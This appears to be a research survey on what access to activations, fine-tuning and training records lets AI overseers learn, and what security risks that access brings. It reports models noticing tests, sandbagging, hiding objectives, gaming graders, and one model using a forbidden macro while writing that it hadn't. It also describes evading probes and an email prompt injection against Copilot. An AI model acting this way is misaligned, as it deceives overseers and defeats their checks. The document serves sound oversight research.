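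A probe takes very little extra computation, so a company can run one on all of its traffic, but it can raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts contain a lie that matters, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real. If another AI model then reviews each flagged transcript, keeping 90% of the real cases and rejecting 99% of the false ones, people have 81 real cases and about 100 false ones left to read.

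### Adding and removing a direction

Steering also starts from a contrast. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they tell the model it is in a test, and average the activations for each set. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

v = average h (test prompts) − average h (control prompts)

They then add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model works on something else:

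h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, and a negative α pushes it away. To remove the direction altogether, researchers subtract whatever part of the activations lies along it:

h′ = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), steering with α = −1 gives (2, 4) and removal gives (0, 4). Both leave the second number unchanged in this example. In a real model, one direction may carry several kinds of information, so researchers who remove it to erase one kind may also erase the others.

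Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest that evaluators can test whether a concept affects a model's answers by erasing it from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, an evaluator might erase a patient's sex to see whether a medical model still gives different advice to men and women. A probe could show only that the activations contain information about the patient's sex, not whether it affects the advice.

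### Translating activations into text

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that produces a written description of an activation without a question to guide it. It uses two further copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, learns to turn an activation into a few short passages of text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that text and learns to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to the original h, which means minimising

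‖h − ĥ‖²

averaged over many activations. The reasoning is that a description from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of the information in it. The tools in the paper recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so a good deal was still missing.

This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered descriptions, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

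In one case the tool led the researchers to a cause they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian long before the reply began, as though the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. An outside evaluator with access to the activations but not the training data could have suspected the same cause but couldn't have confirmed it by finding those examples.

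The tool also improved an AI auditor's results in a test with a planted fault. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor with the tool found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The tool helped the auditor see what connected the odd behaviours, but didn't significantly increase the number it found.

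The result depended on the layer. A tool trained on a layer just before the middle of the model detected the motive, whereas one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what they had in common. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, a single layer provided most of the benefit, so a regulator might let developers offer access to just one. The Haiku experiment suggests that the overseer should at least be able to choose that layer and switch to another.

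### Evidence that models notice tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research tested how evaluation awareness affects OpenAI's o3 by editing the model's chain of thought, not its activations. They measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These opposite effects are good evidence that what o3 writes about being tested influences what it does. An overseer who could edit the model's reasoning could repeat the experiment without seeing any activations. But the experiment can't reveal a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down.

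Anthropic tested whether suspecting a test changes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the experiment from the model's system card. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, the model never took the misaligned action, and in more than 80 of them it said it suspected a test. The researchers built steering vectors from simple contrasts, such as introducing a scenario as fictional versus introducing it as real. When they steered the model away from treating the scenarios as tests, it mentioned tests less often, and with some vectors it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Random vectors had neither effect, so the misbehaviour didn't come just from disturbing the model.

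Most steering settings gave misbehaviour rates between 0% and 5%. Zero failures in 100 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, so the smaller increases could be chance. The highest rate probably overstates the effect, because it was picked from many results. Even at that rate, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time. Anthropic thinks that the model wasn't scheming and that recognising a test mostly reminded it of its principles. A regulator would still want to know that the original score of zero depended partly on the model noticing the test.

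Anthropic used probes and an activation verbaliser to estimate how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so. Apollo Research gives this rate as 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for cases where the model stated its awareness. Anyone who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of the cases. When Anthropic suppressed the related activations, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

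One of Mythos Preview's training tasks forbade macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's activations characterized this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The model's written output contained none of that reasoning.

#### The experiments on Opus 4.6

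The largest set of experiments used Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description of the activations at each token, and counted the model as aware of the test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they found signs of awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, the figure was 26%. In real conversations on Anthropic's website, it was below 1%.

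Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved as it should.

| What they changed | Tests or controls | What happened to measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Compared tests with real use | 16 evaluations, and several kinds of real transcript | Above 5% on ten evaluations, seven of which had no spoken awareness |
| Steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness | Six evaluations | Rose when steered towards it and fell when steered away, on all six |
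| Rewrote the prompts to sound more realistic | 11 evaluations | Stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several differences could be noise |

These checks make it likely that the tool detects something related to evaluation awareness, but they don't make 16% a reliable estimate of how often the model recognises a test. In real coding sessions, the tool flagged two of 50 transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. The researchers therefore treat 4% as a rough noise level, but with only 50 transcripts the true level could be nearly 14%. The rate in ordinary conversations was below 1%, which is more reassuring, though those conversations differ from coding tests in many ways besides being real.

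The tool can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected less awareness than the model expressed. If a suspicion takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 39% chance of including any of them. Even tokens next to the model's stated suspicion sometimes gave no sign of it. The researchers recommend using the measurement to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model is aware.

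### How these tools mislead

A probe may learn something that happened to accompany the label in its training examples. If all the lies came from role-playing exercises, it might detect role-play instead of lying. Goyal and colleagues' auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Henry, who builds probes, cites a similar failure from 2021, when researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to represent one simple concept on one dataset but not on another. He cautions that probes detect the presence of a concept, not an intention. A model explaining fraud to a bank's investigators may have much the same concepts active as one planning it.

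A model can also learn to evade a probe. In an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that Henry describes, attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. They needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. A developer does have that control, and might accidentally train a model to evade a probe by using that probe to reward good behaviour. The developer couldn't train against probes that outside evaluators built and kept private, which is a reason to let evaluators build their own instead of only giving them scores from the company's probes.

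Descriptions of activations can be wrong. One description, produced while Opus 4.6 was working on a poem about a carrot and a rabbit, included a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Reading the prompt is enough to catch that error, but not a false claim about what the model intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were right about broad themes more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens. They trust such claims more and try to confirm them by other methods.

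A correct description can still support the wrong conclusion. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions at that point referred to deception, so a hurried evaluator might have reported that the model was deceiving its user. But those references appeared only as the model gave its answer, and a separate analysis showed that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that more than on the calculator. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

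Steering has side effects too. The researchers tried to make Opus 4.6 end its poem with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" by editing the description and converting the edit into a steering vector. This worked about half the time, and some of the endings were garbled. In AuditBench, steering a model towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have. The Sonnet 4.5 result is open to the same doubt. The vector that removed the idea of a test may also have weakened the model's attention to ethics. The extra misbehaviour would then show how the model acts when it is less mindful of its principles, which may differ from how it acts when it believes a situation is real. Random vectors can't rule this out. Researchers would need to steer the model on tasks where suspicion of a test should make no difference, and check that its behaviour stayed the same.

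### How far companies rely on them

Companies already use activations to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with activation probes at the lowest level, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter, describes similar designs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which a probe that takes little compute selects what a language model should examine further. Anthropic's probes read all the layers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's read one middle layer to detect help with cyberattacks, where known ways around the safeguards still succeed more than 1% of the time. Both systems target misuse by customers, so they are weak evidence that a probe can catch a model pursuing its own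 aims. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a closer case, in which probes detect a model cheating to earn a higher score in training.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce useful results within about 18 months, partly because models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. Tools that turn activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had moved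 towards practical uses a year earlier.

An unreliable monitor can still be worth having if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of serious incidents and a probe misses half. If their misses are unrelated, only 10% of incidents get past both. If the probe misses everything the other monitor misses, 20% still get past both. The probe's overall accuracy isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

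### What outsiders could verify only with this access

If a developer claims that its model behaves well even when it doesn't suspect a test, outsiders can check part of the claim by making their tests more realistic. To check the developer's steering results, they need to steer the model themselves, using vectors they choose and random ones for comparison. They also need activations to check a reported figure for how often the model suspects a test without saying so. And if the developer relies on probes to catch dangerous behaviour, outsiders need to run their own transcripts through those probes and see the scores, because the developer's records may show no alarm only because the probes missed something.

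The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model, so an evaluator who can only read activations can't train them. The developer would have to train them or let the evaluator do so on the developer's servers. The tools are also slow. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation in a million-token transcript would produce about 500 million tokens of text. Evaluators would have to choose which passages to study, perhaps by first running a probe that takes little compute.

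Activations are also useful after an incident, but only if investigators can still run the model. They can recreate the activations by running a saved transcript through the same weights. Henry points out that the 91-page outside report on the Hugging Face break-in never mentions activations. The investigators couldn't query the main model, so they relied mostly on transcripts, some of which the agents had altered. A law giving overseers access to activations would therefore have to require developers to keep any model involved in a serious incident available for overseers to run.

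Researchers could directly test whether this access improves an overseer's verdicts, rather than just producing interesting findings. They would assemble models with and without hidden faults and ask evaluators to estimate the probability that each model had one. All the evaluators would query the models for the same length of time. Some would also receive genuine descriptions of the activations, while others would unknowingly receive descriptions from an unrelated conversation. If both groups became equally suspicious, the descriptions would be swaying evaluators without giving them useful information about the models.

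Researchers could score each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, counting a fault as 1 and no fault as 0. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, access to activations makes evaluators more suspicious of every model.

| | Estimate for a faulty model (score) | Estimate for a sound model (score) | Average score if half are faulty | Average score if one in ten is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
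| Queries only | 30% (0.49) | 30% (0.09) | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Queries and activations | 80% (0.04) | 60% (0.36) | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Access to activations improves the verdicts when half the models are faulty but makes them much worse when only one in ten is. A trial in which most of the models had planted faults could therefore greatly overstate how much the tools would help in practice.

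## What weights, fine-tuning and training records add

Fine-tuning access lets overseers find out what a model could do after a little more training, and training records let them find out how it came to behave as it does. The experimental evidence is much stronger for fine-tuning, partly because outsiders have rarely seen a frontier model's training records.

### Why fine-tuning finds what prompts miss

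Testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. If s(x, w) is how well a model with weights w performs a dangerous task when given prompt x, then

max s(x, w) over the prompts tried ≤ max s(x, w) over all possible prompts

Testers measure the left side, but an attacker with enough time might reach the right side. More testing can raise the left side, but testers never know how large the remaining gap is.

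Fine-tuning avoids much of this search. Developers usually suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, so the knowledge may remain in the weights even though the model no longer uses it in its answers. A few steps of training towards the correct answers can then bring it back without anyone finding the right prompt. A model that never had the knowledge should gain much less from the same steps, because it would have to learn the subject from scratch.

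Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. But fine-tuning changes the model slightly, and the new version could score lower than the original does on its best prompt. The bound therefore isn't guaranteed, and researchers have to test how often it holds.

### How little training brings knowledge back

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model with public weights. They suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology with eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove one kind of knowledge and leave the rest. This produced 65 models, including several versions from each method. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that search for prompts and six that alter the activations or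 weights.

The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would score about 25%, for the original model and four of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
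| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the second model had almost no knowledge of the subject, although most of its knowledge was easy to restore. Every method that left the model generally useful failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. The method in the last row resisted fine-tuning much better, but its models could not easily produce fluent text.

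The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied private prompt attacks that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore failed as an upper bound for five models, or about 8%, so a regulator who relied on it would need a safety margin. The failure rate for frontier models could be quite different, because all 65 models came from the same small one. Che and colleagues got similar results with nine other developer-trained versions of that model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. *TamperBench* (2026) has since put many such attacks into one toolkit with standard measures, which should make results for different models easier to compare.

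A fine-tuned score can also overstate the danger. If customers can't fine-tune a model and its weights never leak, nobody outside the company can use the restored ability unless they find a prompt that brings it out. The score then reflects harsher conditions than the model is expected to face. If customers can fine-tune the model or someone might steal it, the score is a direct estimate of the danger. A law limiting dangerous capability would need to specify whether the limit applied before or after fine-tuning.

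The bound could also fail if a model resisted the training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed this is possible in *Exploration Hacking*, using models they had built to resist reinforcement learning.

### The audit game on sandbagging

Unlike Che and colleagues, who knew which knowledge their models had lost, an overseer who suspects sandbagging doesn't know whether there is anything to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors cope with this uncertainty. One team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Some of the models also had odd but harmless habits that might mislead an auditor. A second team of three or four people had to find the two sandbagging models.

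The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the first phase. They had the weights and could query the models and read their activations, but couldn't train them. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Their assessment of a model counted as correct if they put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for a harmless model.

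| Model | What it really did | Auditors' estimate without fine-tuning | Auditors' estimate with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Nothing harmful | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Nothing harmful | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Nothing harmful | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

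The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, both below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the auditors exaggerated their estimates because the rules rewarded confident answers.

Most of the first-phase mistakes came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Some harmless models improved as much as the sandbaggers when the prompt changed, so improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the auditors' trusted baseline, a small model, made to look larger. The auditors expected more from a larger model, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. Activation probes correctly pointed to deception in Cedar, but harmless habits in other models also triggered the probes, and the auditors didn't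 rely on them.

Fine-tuning on a single worked example from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. Later analysis found it would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points, which would probably have convinced them. Fine-tuning on a different test helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not with a model that underperformed only on one kind of task. Fine-tuning the models to stop refusing requests didn't help with either.

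The same method raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it. The trusted baseline also gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it had occurred. Even for Oak, the gain was a poor measure of how much the model had concealed, since it had really underperformed by only 13 points. A regulator who wants to know how well a model can hack mainly needs the restored score, but one deciding whether to trust the model also needs to know why the first score was lower.

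The auditors had Cedar's weights in both phases, so it was permission to train the model, along with more time, that helped them catch it. A company can give that permission through an interface without handing over a copy of the weights. On this evidence, a legal right to fine-tune would be more useful to overseers than a right to hold the weights but not train the model.

Five models are far too few to estimate a reliable success rate. The researchers also trained both sandbaggers directly to underperform. A model that underperformed strategically, without being trained to, might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning might reveal the strategy, or harder, because its behavior might adapt to the auditors' methods.

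### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran the hidden-objective exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite. The team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed. This is the most direct comparison so far between teams with different access.

But we can't tell from the result whether the weights or the data mattered. The successful team might have found the objective by searching the data, and then an overseer with the data and an ordinary chat window could have done the same. Or it might have noticed something odd in the model's behaviour or activations and used the data to confirm it. Anthropic's later experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5 suggests that training data isn't always necessary, but the AI auditor's success rate was low, so the data could still have made a large difference.

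Taylor and colleagues point out that their game included harmless models designed to draw false accusations, while the hidden-objective audit by Marks and colleagues did not. That audit therefore shows that a team can find a fault when there is one, but not how often the same team would report a fault in a sound model.

### What training data and code can establish

Training data can help an overseer find the cause of a problem, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English speakers in Russian. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that uncovered hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also check the data for signs that someone has poisoned it, and for test questions whose answers the model may have memorised.

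The main obstacle to inspecting training data is its volume. At 300 tokens a minute, one person would need about 94,000 years to read the 14.8 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek's R1 without a break. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem if the dangerous material is rare. If 500 documents out of ten billion were dangerous, an auditor would need to sample about 60 million for a 95% chance of drawing even one. In practice, auditors have to search with software, which works only if they have some idea what to look for. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so inspecting them is more realistic.

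A developer can also disclose more than a list of topics without sharing the data itself. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting what share of the data has both harmless and harmful uses, how much of that material got past the filters, and which languages it appears in. At the fullest level of disclosure, evaluators would run controlled searches of the dataset. A biosecurity evaluator who learned that the filters had worked well in English but poorly in another language would know to test the model in that language first.

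Source code shows how a developer meant to train and test its model. A reviewer can check whether the filters exclude the sources they should, or whether a reported score leaves out failed runs. Casper and colleagues add that the developer's code and settings could save auditors the weeks or months it can take to set up fine-tuning properly.

Code can also reveal whether the training process rewarded or punished what a model wrote in its chain of thought. Such training can teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable while still behaving badly. OpenAI has disclosed that it did this accidentally in some training runs, though it found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. It let outsiders comment on an early draft of its analysis and revised it in response to their main criticisms, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences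 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes similar errors at Anthropic. Someone who could only query the finished models could not have known that their written reasoning was less trustworthy than it seemed.

Reviewers can't tell from the code what a model learned, because the same code produces different models from different data. They also can't confirm that the developer ran the version they were shown unless they have records that tie a particular version of the code and data to a particular checkpoint. The case for reviewing code also rests mostly on argument so far. Casper and colleagues explain what reviewers could look for, but they don't measure how many faults reviewers find.

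Full access also has a theoretical limit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that in one class of networks, a trainer can plant hidden behaviour that no examination of the weights will reliably detect. The paper extends theory that began with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

### What earlier checkpoints show

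During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. Marks and colleagues had used a similar technique to give their model beliefs about what graders prefer. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

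| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader supposedly wanted the task finished, the late checkpoint sided with it 87% of the time, compared with 40% for the early one. The difference between the two copies is more informative than either figure alone. If p is the rate of promise-breaking, the odds are p / (1 − p). Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds by

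(0.87 / 0.13) ÷ (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68

for the late checkpoint and by only about 2 for the early one. The late checkpoint had been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they hadn't taught it to do so. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which is a worrying reason for a model to be honest.

A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences about programming style also influenced later checkpoints more than earlier ones, although the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main evaluations. These checkpoints had no safety training, so we can't infer from these results how the released o3 would behave. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method generally identified the right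 party, but for the model trained to please users, it failed on three of four evaluations.

An outside evaluator would need deep access to repeat this work, because the tests of coding style alone required 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues classify access to checkpoints as black-box, but an evaluator who could only query the checkpoints could not have run the experiment.

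### Assessing the whole training run

In July 2026 Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the o3 study, proposed that outsiders should assess training runs as well as finished models. Its proposal has three tiers.

| Tier | What outsiders examine | What they could learn | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Answers and raw chains of thought from unfinished versions of the model | Whether a worrying tendency appeared and then disappeared from view | Whether the model behaved that way during training itself |
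| Data inspections | Fine-tuning examples, then training tasks and graders, then records of the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and whether one bad dataset caused it | How the developer responded |
| Process reviews | A log of what staff noticed during training and what they changed | Whether repeated fixes taught the model to look well behaved | Whether the log is complete, and how much fixing is too much |

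For the first tier, Apollo Research would rather have outside evaluators query the checkpoints directly than have the developer run their tests, because direct access lets them change the tests as they learn more.

The last tier deals with a problem that no single dataset would reveal. When staff notice alarming reasoning, they may add training examples in which the reasoning looks better. Doing this once may be a sensible correction, but doing it 20 times may teach the model to keep alarming thoughts out of its written reasoning. Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is acceptable.

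Developers already examine their own training, but Apollo Research argues that they mostly look for faults that would make the product worse. Two cases suggest that outsiders would find something to examine. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged its checks on training tasks for Claude Mythos Preview had failed to catch some faulty tasks before it trained on them. Anthropic hadn't measured how well the checks worked. MINT Research also reports OpenAI's finding that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that training then reinforced the cheating. METR's investigators couldn't study this evidence because it was outside their agreed scope.

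A pilot could be small. The developer and the evaluators would pick two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, and the developer would share only the training data used between them. If the later checkpoint had begun to reason about its grader, for example, the cause would probably be in that data.

### The experiment still needed

Nobody has run the same audit with each kind of access separately. Sheshadri and colleagues came close with AuditBench, but they compared querying against tools that read or alter activations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar comparison on models with planted biases in medical decisions. All three white-box tools helped the AI auditor find biases about race, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding biases about age. An experiment that used only one kind of fault could therefore be misleading.

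A better experiment would let every auditor query the models and vary whether they could also read activations, fine-tune, or see training records, covering all eight combinations. The models should include several kinds of fault and plenty of harmless decoys, and every auditor should have the same amount of time.

Suppose one kind of access raises the share of correct verdicts from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

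(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

audits with that access and 94 without it. They don't need a separate set of audits for each kind of access, because every audit counts towards all three comparisons. With 24 audits for each combination, they would need 192 in total. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent 48 person-hours on each model. At that rate, 192 audits would take about 9,200 hours, or five years of one person's work. AI auditors could do most of them much faster, with human teams repeating a sample to check that people benefit from the same kinds of access.

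If auditors who could only query and fine-tune a model did nearly as well as auditors with full access, a law could give overseers most of the benefit through an interface. If training records made the largest difference, overseers would need a right to company information more than deeper access to the model.

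## How much security risk deeper access brings

Access to fine-tuning, activations and training records can help overseers find faults that queries miss, but each kind of access also gives people outside the company a new way to lose, steal or damage something. The harm depends on what leaks, since a developer can often fix a filter weakness that becomes known but can never recall weights posted online. Very little public evidence shows how often evaluators cause such harm, so the published risk ratings are mostly expert judgement.

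### What can go wrong

| Harm | What happens | Example | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Someone gets a file that lets them run the model | Meta's LLaMA appeared on a file-sharing network in 2023 | No |
| Reconstruction from outputs | A rival trains its own model on the answers | OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this | No, but it can block further queries |
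| Loss of trade secrets | Someone learns how to build a similar model | US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of its AI data centres | No |
| Leaked safeguard weaknesses | Someone learns how to get past the protections | Researchers found that instructions hidden in an email could make Microsoft 365's Copilot leak private data | Usually, by fixing the weakness |
| Tampering | Someone alters a model so that it misbehaves | The creator of WormGPT claimed to have retrained a public model on malware data | Yes, if it notices and has a clean copy |
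| Stolen credentials | An intruder logs in as an authorised user | In 2025 attackers used tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot to take data from Salesforce customers | It can cancel the login but not recover the data |
| Access that outlasts the work | An account or folder stays open after it should have closed | An Anthropic contractor left open a folder of guidance used in fine-tuning | It can close the access but not recover the data |

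Hurel and colleagues give these examples but point out that they aren't necessarily about evaluations. Only the LLaMA leak followed from a company deliberately giving outside researchers access to a model.

Trade secrets are probably the hardest of these to protect. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, too much for anyone to memorize. But a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a training method, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge. An evaluator who interviews staff for a week might therefore learn more of commercial value than one who spends a month studying activations. This is a reason against giving overseers access to the company's records and staff, even without access to the weights.

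Lawmakers might worry less about leaked trade secrets than about leaked weights, because a rival that copies a training method mostly hurts the developer. But some leaked methods could also make dangerous capabilities easier to build.

### The access-risk matrix

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means the access clearly helps, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks a combination they didn't rate.

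| Access | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Safeguard bypass | Misuse | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
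| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Theft here includes copying a model by training on its answers. Rebuilding means learning enough about how a developer trained its model to make a similar one. Misuse means causing harm with the capabilities obtained.

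Every kind of access carries some risk, and the ability to change a model's internals carries the most, with four high ratings. That category includes fine-tuning, which helped the auditors most in the sandbagging game. But the high rating for tampering applies to lasting changes that affect everyone who uses the model. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, customers never encounter the altered version.

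Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of stolen credentials as medium or high for seven of the eight kinds of access. They give no rating for the eighth, tools and connections, but elsewhere they list stolen credentials among its risks. A regulator who reduced an evaluator's access from white-box to black-box would therefore still have to worry about stolen credentials.

The ratings don't measure how much risk an evaluator adds. Query access gets a high rating for safeguard bypass, for instance, even though every customer of a released model can already query it. The matrix also puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, so an evaluator who sees one layer's activations through an interface gets the same high rating for theft as one who can read the whole weights file.

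Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to revision. They developed the ratings through three online workshops and consultations, drawing on 39 experts, including evaluators and people from AI companies. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and companies disclose too few incidents to show which ones are common. Google supported the project and would have to open its models to evaluators under a stricter law. The recommendation that security concerns shouldn't impede safety-critical evaluation doesn't obviously serve a company that wants to keep evaluators out, but ratings from a group without a developer's support would still be useful.

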